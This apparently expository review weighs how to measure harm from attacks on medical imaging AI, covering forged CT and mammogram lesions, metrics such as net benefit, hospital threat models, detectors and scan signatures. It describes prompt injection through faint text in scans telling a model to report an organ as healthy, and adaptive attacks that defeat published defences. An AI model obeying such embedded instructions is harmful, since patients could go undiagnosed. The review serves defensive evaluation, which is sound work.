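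The team also tried a cruder forgery, pasting ready-made nodules into ten scans without fitting them to the surrounding lung. One of the radiologists identified all ten as fake but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

Mammogram forgeries of the same period had a similar weakness. In *Injecting and removing suspicious features in breast imaging with CycleGAN*, Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2019) asked three radiologists to look for suspicious lesions and to judge whether each image had been manipulated. With very small images (256 pixels square), the radiologists could not tell altered images from originals, but the alterations had no clear effect on how well they detected cancer. With larger images, the alterations cut the AUC for detecting cancer from 0.80 to 0.37, but the radiologists could usually tell that an image had been manipulated (AUC 0.94). Forgeries that mislead radiologists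 without being noticed were harder to make for mammograms than *CT-GAN* alone would suggest.

These experiments are strong evidence against relying on radiologists when an attacker has changed the anatomy shown in a scan. But the radiologists in *CT-GAN* made their mistakes without any AI advising them, and a patient at a hospital without AI would be in the same danger. The drop in a classifier's accuracy on forged scans is therefore a poor measure of the harm the classifier adds. At worst, the classifier adds a second wrong result, which may make the radiologist more confident in their own mistake.

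### Fakes made with newer tools

Forgery has become easier since 2019. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) report in *MedForge* that text-guided image editors can now convincingly add or remove lesions in real scans, and they collected realistic edits covering 19 conditions. In recent studies, however, radiologists have mostly viewed fully synthetic images, and they were asked to judge whether the image was real rather than whether the patient was ill.

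The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) announced one of the larger studies. Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine and colleagues recruited 17 radiologists from 12 centres and used 264 X-rays, half of them AI-generated. The radiologists, who did not know the study's purpose, first rated the technical quality of a set that included images made with ChatGPT. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%. Years of experience made no difference here either.

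The same radiologists also interpreted the X-rays, and JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* puts their diagnostic accuracy at about 92% on both real and fake images. For a fake image, an accurate diagnosis is one that matches what the generator drew. The accuracy on fakes is the most worrying number in the study, because it suggests that radiologists would diagnose fractures that patients do not have.

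Among the recent studies, *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing edited patient scans. It used general-purpose image models from OpenAI and Google to make fake X-rays of four conditions, including pneumonia and a collapsed lung. Some fakes came from a text description alone. For others, the model also received a normal X-ray from a real person of the same sex and similar age, and added the disease to it. Four radiologists spotted 56.1% of the text-only fakes but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray, or 45.0% overall. They mistook 7.6% of the real X-rays for fakes.

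With such a false-alarm rate, radiologists' unaided judgment would be nearly useless for spotting fakes in a hospital. In the experiment, 80% of the images were fake. Suppose, for illustration, that only one X-ray in 10,000 were fake. Radiologists who performed as they did in the experiment would have a 45% chance of spotting it and would reject about 760 genuine X-rays. In practice they would soon stop looking for fakes, and would then probably catch fewer than 45%.

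Wang and colleagues also ran a test that resembles comparing an X-ray with an earlier one. They took the fakes of the second kind that each radiologist had missed, showed them again beside a real X-ray, and asked which was artificial. The radiologists chose correctly 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This lends some support to the idea that earlier scans protect patients. But the real X-ray came from a different person, and the radiologists knew that one image in each pair was fake. A patient's own previous X-ray ought to be a better comparison, because ribs and old scars should match, but no one in a hospital tells the radiologist that one of the two is forged. Many patients also have no earlier scan. And if the attacker edits the patient's own X-ray, the ribs and scars will match anyway. The only clue will then be the lesion, and real lesions often appear between scans.

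Results for CT and MRI look no better. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a study by Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh, in which 182 radiologists correctly identified 75.0% of AI-generated images and 83.4% of real ones. They did best on X-rays (91%) and worst on CT (70%), but the test contained only 20 fakes, and the researchers did not consider the difference between scan types statistically significant. Only 24% of the radiologists recognised the most convincing fake, a CT scan of the head, as AI-generated. *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, which aimed to help plan treatment for pituitary tumours, tested two neuroradiologists on synthetic MRI scans. They did even worse, labelling 19.3% of the synthetic images and 16.7% of the real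 ones as synthetic, which is about what guessing would produce.

Software may eventually detect fake scans better than people do. The detector in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) outperformed human experts across several types of scan. But according to *HexMIL* (2026), detectors still have trouble with fakes from generators that were not in their training data, and an attacker can choose a new generator. Mirsky and colleagues prefer to have the scanner attach a digital signature to each scan, so nobody has to judge by eye whether an image is authentic.

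A radiologist can miss a forgery without the patient coming to harm. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* describes a hypothetical case in which a radiologist finds a 12 mm nodule on a forged chest X-ray and recommends a follow-up CT. The patient then has a biopsy, with a 5% risk of a collapsed lung, for a nodule that never existed. The case skips a step, because a genuine CT would have shown no nodule and most doctors would have stopped there. The attacker would have to forge the CT as well. A false finding usually leads to more tests, and each one is another chance to discover the forgery. When a finding has been removed, the patient goes home without further tests, and the next chance may come only with symptoms or the next routine scan. In *CT-GAN*, a warning also helped radiologists least with removed findings.

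### When a radiologist is a real safeguard

The view that radiologists stop most of the harm is reasonable only if the visible image is intact and the radiologist judges it independently of the AI.

A hospital can't learn from accuracy under attack whether the first condition holds. Pal and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both made classifiers fail badly, but in the atelectasis task the clinician could nearly always still read the original finding from the image, while the forged mammograms were meant to leave no such finding to read. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by reporting both the drop in accuracy and how often the attack changes a radiologist's unaided reading. Pal and colleagues began to do this, but very few papers on attacks involve a radiologist.

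The second condition depends on how the hospital uses the software. A radiologist who finishes reading the scan before seeing the output at least starts with an independent judgement. One who opens a scan with the software's marks on it, or who edits a report the software drafted, may not form one. Only experiments with wrong AI advice can show how often these radiologists trust what they see in the scan over what the software reports. The condition cannot hold when software clears normal mammograms by itself. When software only sorts the worklist, an independent judgement may still come too late.

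## The view that accuracy under attack is the wrong measure

People who hold the first two views disagree about how much harm a radiologist can prevent, but they all start from the drop in a classifier's accuracy. People who hold a third view argue that this drop doesn't set an upper or lower limit on harm, because a small drop can accompany a lot of harm and a large drop can accompany none. They also argue that it can't be used to rank models by harm, since the model with the bigger drop may be the safer one to install. They think a hospital should test the radiologist and the software together.

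In a July 2026 editorial in *Radiology*, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston argued that evaluation should move from algorithms alone to complete diagnostic systems, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They were commenting on an experiment in which mammography software made ordinary mistakes on unaltered scans, not on attacks. Their argument easily extends to attack benchmarks, though, because these test only the algorithm.

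### Which errors, and in which patients

Gabriel and Yusuf's attack reduced a chest X-ray model's accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%, but their results for each class do not appear to show the large increase in missed disease that readers might expect from that drop.

| 50 X-rays per class | Correct, unaltered | Correct, attacked | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 50 | 36 | 13 called other pneumonia, 1 called normal |
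| Other pneumonia | 45 | 35 | 15 called COVID-19 or normal |
| Normal | 39 | 21 | 24 called other pneumonia, 5 called COVID-19 |

(The counts under attack give the paper's 61.3% figure rather than 62.0%.)

Gabriel and Yusuf describe the 13 COVID-19 patients labelled with another pneumonia as missed diagnoses. The wrong label could matter, for example if the clinic fails to isolate the patient. But the software still flagged 49 of the 50 COVID-19 X-rays as abnormal, so somebody would probably have looked further. The largest change was among healthy people, where the share of correct answers fell from 78% to 42%. Gabriel and Yusuf call this their most alarming clinical finding, because false alarms could overwhelm a small clinic.

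Two thirds of the test images show disease. Suppose instead that 1,000 people have an X-ray at a screening clinic and 50 of them are ill, half with COVID-19 and half with another type of pneumonia. Without an attack, the model raises a false alarm for 22% of the 950 healthy people, or 209. Under attack, it does so for 58%, or 551.

The number of missed illnesses changes much less. The paper's precision figures imply that the model called 2 of the 100 diseased test images normal before the attack, or one missed patient among the clinic's 50. Under attack, the number depends on how many of the 15 misclassified pneumonia images the model called normal. It would still miss about one patient if it called none of them normal, and eight if it called all of them normal. The attack therefore adds 342 false alarms and at most seven missed illnesses, so the 27-point drop is mainly a problem of false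 alarms.

Prevalence also changes how far accuracy drops. With the same model, attack and results in each class, accuracy falls by 28 points on the test set but by 35 points in this imaginary clinic, where a larger share of people are healthy. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, warn that comparing accuracy between samples with different prevalence is generally not meaningful. Papers on attacks often make such comparisons.

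A different attacker might alter only the 50 ill people's X-rays and get the software to call them all normal. If an answer counts as correct whenever it rightly labels a person ill or healthy, accuracy falls from 79.0% to 74.1%. This is about a seventh of the earlier drop, yet the software now misses all 50 ill people. If the attacker made the software call all 1,000 X-rays normal, its accuracy would rise to 95%.

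Accuracy gives these results because it counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) similarly objects that developers train medical networks to optimise accuracy or AUC, although a missed diagnosis is often much more dangerous than a false positive.

### The threshold and the software's confidence

Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not depend on the decision threshold, but it measures only how well a model ranks patients, not whether its probabilities are right. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX has an AUC of 0.91. If someone divided all its estimates by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, because the women would stay in the same order. But using the model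 would now mean advising against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk. An attack that lowered every score in the same proportion would also leave the AUC unchanged while making the software useless at its usual threshold.

Statisticians disagree about how serious this is. Flores and colleagues argue that the AUC often makes a model look more reliable than it will be in use, because it measures how well the model would perform if its scores were ideally calibrated. (A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the scans it scores at 30% show disease.) Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" and recommend reporting it as a measure of ranking. But they agree that no AUC, however high, shows that a model is useful.

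They criticize accuracy more strongly, calling it "improper" at most thresholds doctors would use. A measure is proper if, on average, no model can score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. When they adjusted ADNEX so that its estimates matched the observed frequencies more closely, every strictly proper measure improved but accuracy got worse, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected the adjustment.

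A wrong answer with a score of 51% also lowers accuracy as much as one with a score of 99.9%, although a radiologist might treat them very differently. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment with manipulated AI advice, in which the researchers suggest that radiologists may give too much weight to the AI's confidence when the image is ambiguous. The 2018 experiments showed that attacked software can give wrong answers with very high confidence.

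Developers are trying to make software report its uncertainty. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography system, presented at the Radiological Society of North America's conference, that indicates how reliable its reading is. This could help with ordinary errors. But an attacker who can change the score may also be able to change the reliability estimate, and a benchmark that reports only accuracy would not show that the estimate had changed.

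### Whether the software and the radiologist make the same mistakes

A radiologist protects patients from the software's errors only by getting those cases right. Suppose the radiologist and the software each miss 10% of tumours when working alone. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of tumours go undetected. If both miss the same faint tumours, 10% do, even though the software's accuracy is the same in both cases.

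The mammography experiment behind the editorial gives some idea of how much the errors overlap. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool. The cases included 14 healthy mammograms that the tool wrongly flagged and 14 cancers that it missed.

On the healthy mammograms, the readers working alone had a median specificity of only 21%. They flagged most of the same scans as the software, so they were a poor safeguard here even before seeing its output. On the cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity working alone was 71%, so they did not share most of those errors. Their sensitivity fell to 39% when they saw the software's output.

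This result is good evidence for the third view. Separate tests would show that the software missed these cancers and suggest that the readers could find most of them. Only testing the two together showed that the readers largely failed as a safeguard. The experiment was small, and the readers had little experience working with AI, which may have affected how much they relied on it.

It also mattered whether the software's error was a false alarm or a miss. On the healthy scans that the software had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose to 39% with its help. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna drew the same contrast in a second editorial, saying that experienced radiologists handled false prompts well but were misled when a prompt was missing. If this holds for chest X-rays, a radiologist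 would reject many of the 342 extra false alarms in the example above, but the health workers whom Gabriel and Yusuf have in mind might not.

Similar concerns arise in other specialties. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of software for eye disease, recommends comparing the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, because the combination "represents clinical reality". A study of adversarial attacks could test the same three arms on altered images.

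### Weighing errors by their cost

Researchers can correct for some of these omissions without recruiting any radiologists. The commonest method in medicine is decision-curve analysis, which rests on a quantity called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of ill people the software flags, FP is the number of healthy people it flags, and N is the number of people tested. The threshold probability, t, is the risk of disease at which a doctor would just be willing to act. For ADNEX, doctors often use 10%, which means they would accept nine unnecessary extensive operations on women to treat one malignant tumour.

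The weight t/(1 − t) follows from that indifference. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who is ill and H the harm of treating someone who is not. At the threshold the expected benefit and harm are equal, so

t × B = (1 − t) × H, which gives H/B = t/(1 − t)

At 10%, the harm of a false alarm is therefore one ninth of the benefit of finding an illness. Choosing t is a medical judgment, and doctors differ. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range from 5% (19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones).

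Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, give an equivalent formula in terms of prevalence (P), sensitivity and specificity:

net benefit = P × sensitivity − (1 − P) × (1 − specificity) × t/(1 − t)

A model is worth using only if it has a higher net benefit than both flagging everyone and flagging nobody. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

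Return to the imaginary clinic and set t at 10%. Without an attack, the software finds 49 of the 50 illnesses and raises 209 false alarms:

49/1,000 − (209/1,000) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.049 − 0.023 = 0.026

This is equivalent to finding 26 illnesses per 1,000 people with no false alarms. The table compares it with the real attack and with the invented attack that hides every illness. The comparison with the real attack uses the pessimistic assumption that the model called all 15 misclassified pneumonia images normal.

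| Per 1,000 people, 50 ill | No attack | Gabriel and Yusuf's attack | Invented attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illnesses found | 49 | 42 | 0 |
| False alarms | 209 | 551 | 209 |
| Accuracy, ill versus healthy | 79.0% | 44.1% | 74.1% |
| Net benefit at t = 10% | 0.026 | −0.019 | −0.023 |
| Net benefit at t = 5% | 0.038 | 0.013 | −0.011 |

The invented attack reduces accuracy much less than the other attack, but it leaves a lower net benefit at both thresholds. The last two rows also show that the same drop in accuracy can have different practical consequences. At the 10% threshold, the clinic would do better to switch off the attacked software and flag nobody. At the 5% threshold, where a missed illness counts for more, even the attacked software is better than flagging nobody or everyone, both of which have a net benefit of zero.

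These figures are only illustrative. Analysts normally set the software's own threshold to t, whereas this model chose the most likely of three classes. A clinic willing to accept many false alarms would use a lower threshold, which would change all the counts. The calculation also treats COVID-19 and other pneumonia as one condition, so the 13 mislabelled COVID-19 images do not reduce the net benefit. Quintana and colleagues addressed this problem in their work on grading dehydration in patients in Bangladesh. They calculated net benefit separately for each division between the classes, then averaged the results, weighted by clinical importance.

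Prevalence in the clinic may also be uncertain. Flores and colleagues propose a score that averages cost-weighted performance over a plausible range of prevalences, so the hospital needs only upper and lower limits for the prevalence.

None of these measures includes the radiologist. Net benefit assumes that someone acts on every output, so in a hospital where radiologists don't, it would have to be calculated from their final decisions. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that software can do harm even when its predictions remain accurate in use, through what they call harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if a model predicts that a patient will do badly, doctors may withhold treatment, and the patient then does badly as a result, which makes the prediction look correct.

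### Attack success and image quality

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, April 2026) also concludes that one number is not enough, but using a different method. The team compared the attack success rate, the percentage of altered images that a model gets wrong, with three measures of how much the attack changes the image. Two measure similarity to the original (SSIM and PSNR), and the third measures the overall size of the change (L₂). The team tested seven networks against seven attacks at five strengths, on one collection of chest X-rays and three of other medical images, 3,500 combinations in total.

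The attack success rate had almost no correlation with SSIM (−0.11), PSNR (−0.04) or L₂ (0.03). Making the attack 16 times stronger, from about two grey levels to 32, barely changed the success rate. When the team developed attacks on one convolutional network, the older type of image model, and tried them on another, the rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%. A conspicuous attack could therefore have the same success rate as one that no radiologist would notice.

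That is a sensible reason to report both numbers, but the correlations are weak evidence. The team used networks trained on everyday photographs and did not retrain them on medical images. There is no reason to expect such a network to recognise nine kinds of tissue under a microscope, and guessing among nine classes would be wrong 89% of the time. The success rate counts every wrong answer, including those the model would have given anyway, so it was probably high before the attack began and had little room to rise. Gabriel and Yusuf did retrain their network, and in their experiment stronger attacks lowered accuracy further.

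The close agreement that Curl and colleagues found between PSNR and L₂ is also unsurprising, because PSNR is calculated from the same pixel differences. Even a well-measured correlation with image quality would not be direct evidence about injury. Curl and colleagues still state that misclassification "can translate directly into patient harm", which critics of the metric dispute.

### The case for keeping the metric

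Defenders of accuracy under attack can reply that it is easy to measure. A developer needs a test set, a computer and some public software, and can repeat the test after every update, whereas a study with ten radiologists takes months. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) argues that robustness to attack should be a "first-class metric" in design and FDA approval, and calls for mandatory testing.

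Hospitals could also use a standard metric to compare products if developers all ran the same test, but the tests differ a lot. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), which examines how developers might assess robustness under the EU's AI Act, contrasts two cases in which developers reported AUC before and after a disturbance. In one, they used six kinds of attack at three strengths each, and in the other, they trained the model on one dataset and tested it on another, so the two changes in AUC measure different things. Regulators could fix this by prescribing the attack, its strength and the test images, but a strong enough attack brings the accuracy of most ordinary models close to zero, and then the metric cannot rank them.

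The better argument for the metric is Finlayson's point that failure under attack reveals a real defect, whether or not anyone ever attacks the system. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) investigated what that defect is in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They altered training images slightly so that a network assigned each one to a different, randomly chosen class, then relabelled each image with that class. To a radiologist, the images would have looked unchanged but wrongly labelled. The team trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

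The new network scored 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would score 50%, and 59.2% on tissue images, where guessing would score 11%. If it had learned only what people can see, it should have done no better than guessing, so the faint patterns that attacks exploit carry real information about disease, and networks use them.

Relying on such patterns causes problems even when no one is attacking the network. Mouton and colleagues also trained networks to resist attacks, which forces them to rely on sturdier features, and tested them on images with blur, noise, compression and similar faults.

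| Balanced accuracy | Ordinary training | Trained to resist attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue images, clean | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue images, with faults | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, with faults | 27.7% | 60.9% |

This supports the defenders of accuracy under attack, because the networks that did well under attack also did much better on faulty images. But a hospital that chose software by this measure could lose accuracy on clean images, which are presumably what most patients would have. The resistant networks were 2 to 12 points less accurate on those. Chest X-rays were the only one of the five tasks in which the resistant network was not the best on faulty images. The images were only 32 pixels square, and the team added the faults artificially, so the results may not apply to a radiology department.

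Developers concerned about poor images can test their software on them directly. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) proposes a standard set of realistic image faults. Such a test would be nearly as easy to run as an attack benchmark, and it would measure a problem that hospitals already have. It would not show how the software behaves when someone deliberately looks for its weakest point, which only an attack can test.

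## How often damaging images would reach a hospital's AI

Attack benchmarks test software on the images most likely to make it fail, but those images can endanger patients only if they reach a hospital's AI. The probability of one arriving, P(D), is the first term in the chain from altered scan to injury. Benchmarks set P(D) to 1, but nobody has measured it in a hospital, either for scans altered on purpose or for scans that come out blurred or badly exposed.

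### What an attacker needs

An attacker has to reach the scan before the AI reads it. The scanner's control computer usually sends each scan to the PACS over the hospital's internal network. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues explain that someone could change a scan in storage or in transit. An intruder who controls the PACS server can reach every scan, while one who controls a single radiologist's computer can reach only some. A quick search at the time found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers open to the internet. Intruders can also get in through a phishing email or a dishonest employee.

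The team tested physical access at a working hospital, with its permission. They waited at night until the cleaners opened the doors, then spent 30 seconds connecting a small device between a CT scanner and the network. They could control the device from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, the scanner sent the scan twice, once over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted, and the device captured it in readable form both times. Within ten minutes the team also had the passwords of more than 27 members of staff. They learned that hospitals commonly leave this internal traffic unencrypted, partly because old equipment can't handle encryption.

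This is good evidence that an intruder could have altered patients' scans at that hospital. But it comes from one hospital several years ago, and it doesn't show how often intruders actually alter scans.

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* that an attacker needs both access and some knowledge of the model to fool the AI with faint noise. An attacker could buy the product and extract the network to get all the model's internal values, which would make the attack easy. An attacker who knows only what data the developer used has to develop the attack on a substitute model, as in the 2018 black-box experiments, and it may not work on the hospital's.

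An intruder who can change a scan's pixels could forge anatomy, which is simpler than adding adversarial noise. The forged tumours in *CT-GAN* misled both the radiologists and the AI, and making them required no knowledge of the hospital's software. Where radiologists read every scan, an attacker who wanted to injure a patient would do better with forgery. Noise makes more sense if the software decides alone, or if an auditor might inspect the image later. The noise attacks that benchmarks measure are therefore probably rarer than tampering in general.

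### Who would want to

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of security research on healthcare AI, list the people and organisations that might attack it.

| Possible attacker | Possible motive | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Hide a stigmatised condition or move up a surgery waiting list | None, except to data they supply themselves |
| Doctor or nurse | Bill for unnecessary treatment | Can submit images and see the output |
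| AI service provider | Learn private information | Training data and sometimes the model |
| Insurer or similar organisation | Profit that depends on the AI's output | Limited, so likely to need a partner |
| Cybercriminal | Ransom, stolen data or disruption | Known flaws in PACS and old operating systems |

According to Chang and colleagues, insurers may have the most money at stake, but they have little access. Doctors have more access, but a dishonest doctor can simply bill for treatment that never took place. As an example of insurance fraud, the review cites a US case in which prosecutors charged 193 people over schemes that caused $1.6 billion in losses.

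Criminals usually choose ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. It requires no knowledge of the hospital's AI, and the victim notices at once and has an urgent reason to pay. An invisible change to a scan earns nothing unless the criminal tells the hospital about it. Mirsky and colleagues describe a possible scheme in which the attacker alters a few scans, then demands payment for revealing which ones. Behrends reports in *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* that Renato Cuocolo, a radiologist at the University of Salerno, raised a similar possibility at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology in Vienna.

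This kind of blackmail could harm patients, because the hospital could no longer trust any scan in its archive. Crude alterations would be enough, and a believable threat might be too. The blackmailer would not need to fool a classifier, so a model's accuracy under attack doesn't indicate how great the danger is.

The radiologist Anton Becker, who led one of the mammogram forgery studies, and the security researcher David Gugelmann were sceptical about the whole threat in *AI-cyberterrorism in radiology*, an AuntMinnie opinion article from about 2019. They pointed out that every such attack depends on some other weakness, such as poor security at night. Careless organisations had already left the data of millions of patients open to the web, where it could be exploited without AI. Most healthcare organisations spent less than 3% to 6% of their IT budget on security, compared with at least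 15% in other industries such as banking. Becker and Gugelmann recommended fixing the obvious weaknesses first.

They are probably right about priorities, but their argument is less reassuring about the size of the risk, because someone who did want to alter scans could get in through the same gaps.

### What attackers are known to have done

Official counts of cyberattacks on healthcare are high. *Radiology vs. ransomware* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports at least 289 cyber incidents at EU healthcare providers in 2024, more than in any other essential sector. Ransomware accounted for an estimated 71% of the incidents that disrupted patient care. In the United States, the FBI recorded 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at healthcare organisations in 2025. The US Office for Civil Rights reported 725 breaches and ransomware attacks for 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *White paper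 endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*.

Ransomware can injure patients by delaying their care, even if no software misreads a scan. In 2021, somebody in Ireland's health service clicked on a phishing email, and ransomware spread unnoticed for several weeks before it encrypted every connected system. Brendan Kelly, a radiologist who described the case at ECR 2026, said recovery took months. Researchers have more often studied altered inputs that fool a model, which were the subject of 43.8% of the studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed. Only 8.2% concerned attacks that stop a model from working.

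There is much less information about radiology. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, told Healthcare in Europe that there are no published data on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments. Chen also said that such attacks had "increased exponentially since 2000", which would be hard to establish without data. News reports do not appear to include a confirmed case of someone altering a patient's scan to fool a hospital's AI. The incident files of health services and regulators would be a better guide, since a hospital might never announce such a case.

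Even if nobody has published a case, some could have happened. Becker and Gugelmann cite an average of more than 200 days for an organisation to notice an intruder in its network. The consequences can take even longer to emerge. *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* (Scroxton, 2026) reports that an NHS trust had only just confirmed the theft of its patients' data in a 2024 ransomware attack on a laboratory company. *Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that reporting delays and secrecy may hide some threats. Stolen data often turn up for sale, but the only trace of an altered scan might be a wrong diagnosis that looks like an ordinary mistake.

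England has somewhat more than 2 million AI-supported chest X-rays a year, so attackers would have to alter more than 200 of them a year for P(D) from attacks to reach one in 10,000.

Attackers would probably not spread their attacks evenly across hospitals. Suppose an intruder stays in one hospital's network for 200 days, and the AI there reads 200 X-rays a day. The intruder could alter 40,000 scans, or about 2% of the national total, at that hospital alone. But radiologists would soon notice if the software was wrong about nearly everyone, so an intruder who wanted to stay hidden could alter only a few. An attack on a shared supplier could reach more hospitals at once. *Mitigating Cyber Risk* (Hardner, 2026) describes a warning from two American radiology societies that outside cloud and AI services may become a single point of failure. P(D) from attacks may therefore be almost zero at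 most hospitals in most years, and briefly much higher at a few.

### Instructions hidden in images

Some newer software reads text as well as images, so an attacker may be able to write an instruction on the scan, a technique called prompt injection. Behrends reports that Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature Communications* in 2025 with several kinds of medical image, including CT, MRI and ultrasound. They hid short instructions in tiny or very faint lettering, including one to name the organ but describe it as healthy, and showed that such text can make AI decision-support tools disregard disease.

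Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli, a radiologist at University Hospital Basel, explained at ECR 2026 that language models are vulnerable because they receive both instructions and data as ordinary language. Anyone with an internet connection can now carry out an attack that once took advanced programming skills. Becker, who chaired the session, said that this and the other attacks discussed there work on all the major commercial models.

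Hidden instructions could raise P(D) because the attacker needs no copy of the network and perhaps no access to the hospital's systems. Patients often bring scans from elsewhere on a disc. Reza Forghani, a neuroradiologist at the American hospital group AdventHealth, warned in Healthcare in Europe that hospitals should never load discs or USB drives without checking them rigorously. His main concern was malware, but a disc could also carry an altered image. Kelly considers DICOM headers, the text fields attached to each scan, particularly vulnerable. A patient who hoped for earlier surgery might manage to alter a disc, even if they could never break into the PACS.

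An instruction written in an image can only work on software that interprets text. A conventional classifier that only scores X-rays for a collapsed lung cannot follow it, although the lettering might change the score as any other mark might. Products that draft reports are more likely to use a language model, but few UK radiology departments had them in 2025.

The usual adversarial benchmarks don't test attacks that add text to a scan. They limit the change to each pixel to ε, whereas lettering can change a few pixels by much more, and its effect depends on what the words mean. A model could do well on these benchmarks and still follow an instruction written in the corner of a scan.

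The possible damage grows if the software can also carry out tasks by itself, as AI agents do. MedicalExpo's *Do No Harm* reports that speakers at ECR 2026 also discussed these agents. Kelly proposed that once an agent has read something from outside, its permissions should drop to those of whoever wrote it, so an agent that had opened a stranger's disc could do only what the stranger could.

### Detecting altered scans

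Hospitals could lower P(D) by catching altered scans before the AI's output reaches anyone. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) reports detecting up to 99.8% of attacks. The method adds weak random noise to each incoming scan and compares the model's scores before and after. The noise should barely change the score of a genuine scan, but it disrupts the precise pattern an attack relies on, so the score of an attacked scan swings back towards the right answer. The software repeats this eight times, takes the median change, and raises an alarm if it is unusually large.

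The 99.8% is the best result from 36 combinations of attack, network and scan type. On average, the method detected 94.8% of the attacked images and raised a false alarm on 3.0% of the genuine ones. That average excludes attacks that failed to change the output. When Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska included failed attacks in a test of one chest X-ray model, the detection rate was 86.1%, although missing a failed attack does no harm.

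False alarms are a bigger problem, as they are when radiologists look for fakes by eye. If someone altered one of 10,000 scans, the detector would probably catch it but would also flag about 300 genuine ones.

The attacks in this test were also fairly easy to detect. Each one stopped as soon as the model's answer changed, so many of the altered images were probably only just over the decision threshold, and a little noise could change the answer back. An attacker who knew about the detector could keep altering the image until the wrong answer survived the noise. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that nobody can design an attack that gets around their method, but they report no attempt to design one.

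Levy and colleagues made that attempt against five earlier defences, all from reputable conferences. They first repeated the attacks that the defences' developers had used. Then they calculated new alterations, each designed to get past the defence and fool the network at the same time. The table gives the accuracy of the defended models on X-rays and CT scans.

| Defence | Scans | Unaltered | Developers' own attack | Attack designed around the defence |
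|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual activity in the network | Chest X-ray | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Average of several networks | Lung CT | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Built-in noise remover | Chest X-ray | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Extra layers meant to resist attack | Chest X-ray | 84.6% | 50.0% | 22.9% |
| Detector plus training on altered images | Chest X-ray | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |

The first two defences did very well against attackers who ignored them but were almost useless once attackers took them into account. The noise remover failed even though the attack used only substitute networks with the same design. For the average of several networks and the extra layers, Levy and colleagues had to replace the original network because it performed poorly on their images, so those two results may not apply exactly to the published versions. Still, the new detector's 94.8% was measured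 against attackers who ignored it, and hospitals should not expect it to hold against an informed attacker.

### Signing the scan

Levy and colleagues recommend that hospitals secure the network and verify each file rather than try to recognise suspicious pixels. A digital signature can verify a file. The scanner first runs a calculation, called a hash, that reduces the whole file to a short code. Changing even one pixel produces a different code. The scanner then creates the signature by encrypting the code with a private key that no other machine has. When the AI receives the scan, it decrypts the signature with a matching public key, calculates the hash again from the file, and compares the two codes. If they differ, the file has changed since the scanner signed it.

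Unlike a detector, a signature check works equally well whatever the attack looks like, including faint noise, a forged tumour and attacks nobody has invented yet. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already has a field for signatures, and some scanners can create them. But signatures only offer protection if the AI and the radiologist's workstation check them.

Signatures also do not help if the attacker steals the scanner's key or changes the image before the scanner signs it. A scan from another clinic may have no signature. Legitimate processing such as compression also changes the file, so the system doing it has to check the old signature and add a new one. A scan that was blurred when the scanner produced it will still have a valid signature.

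### Why the size of a fault says little

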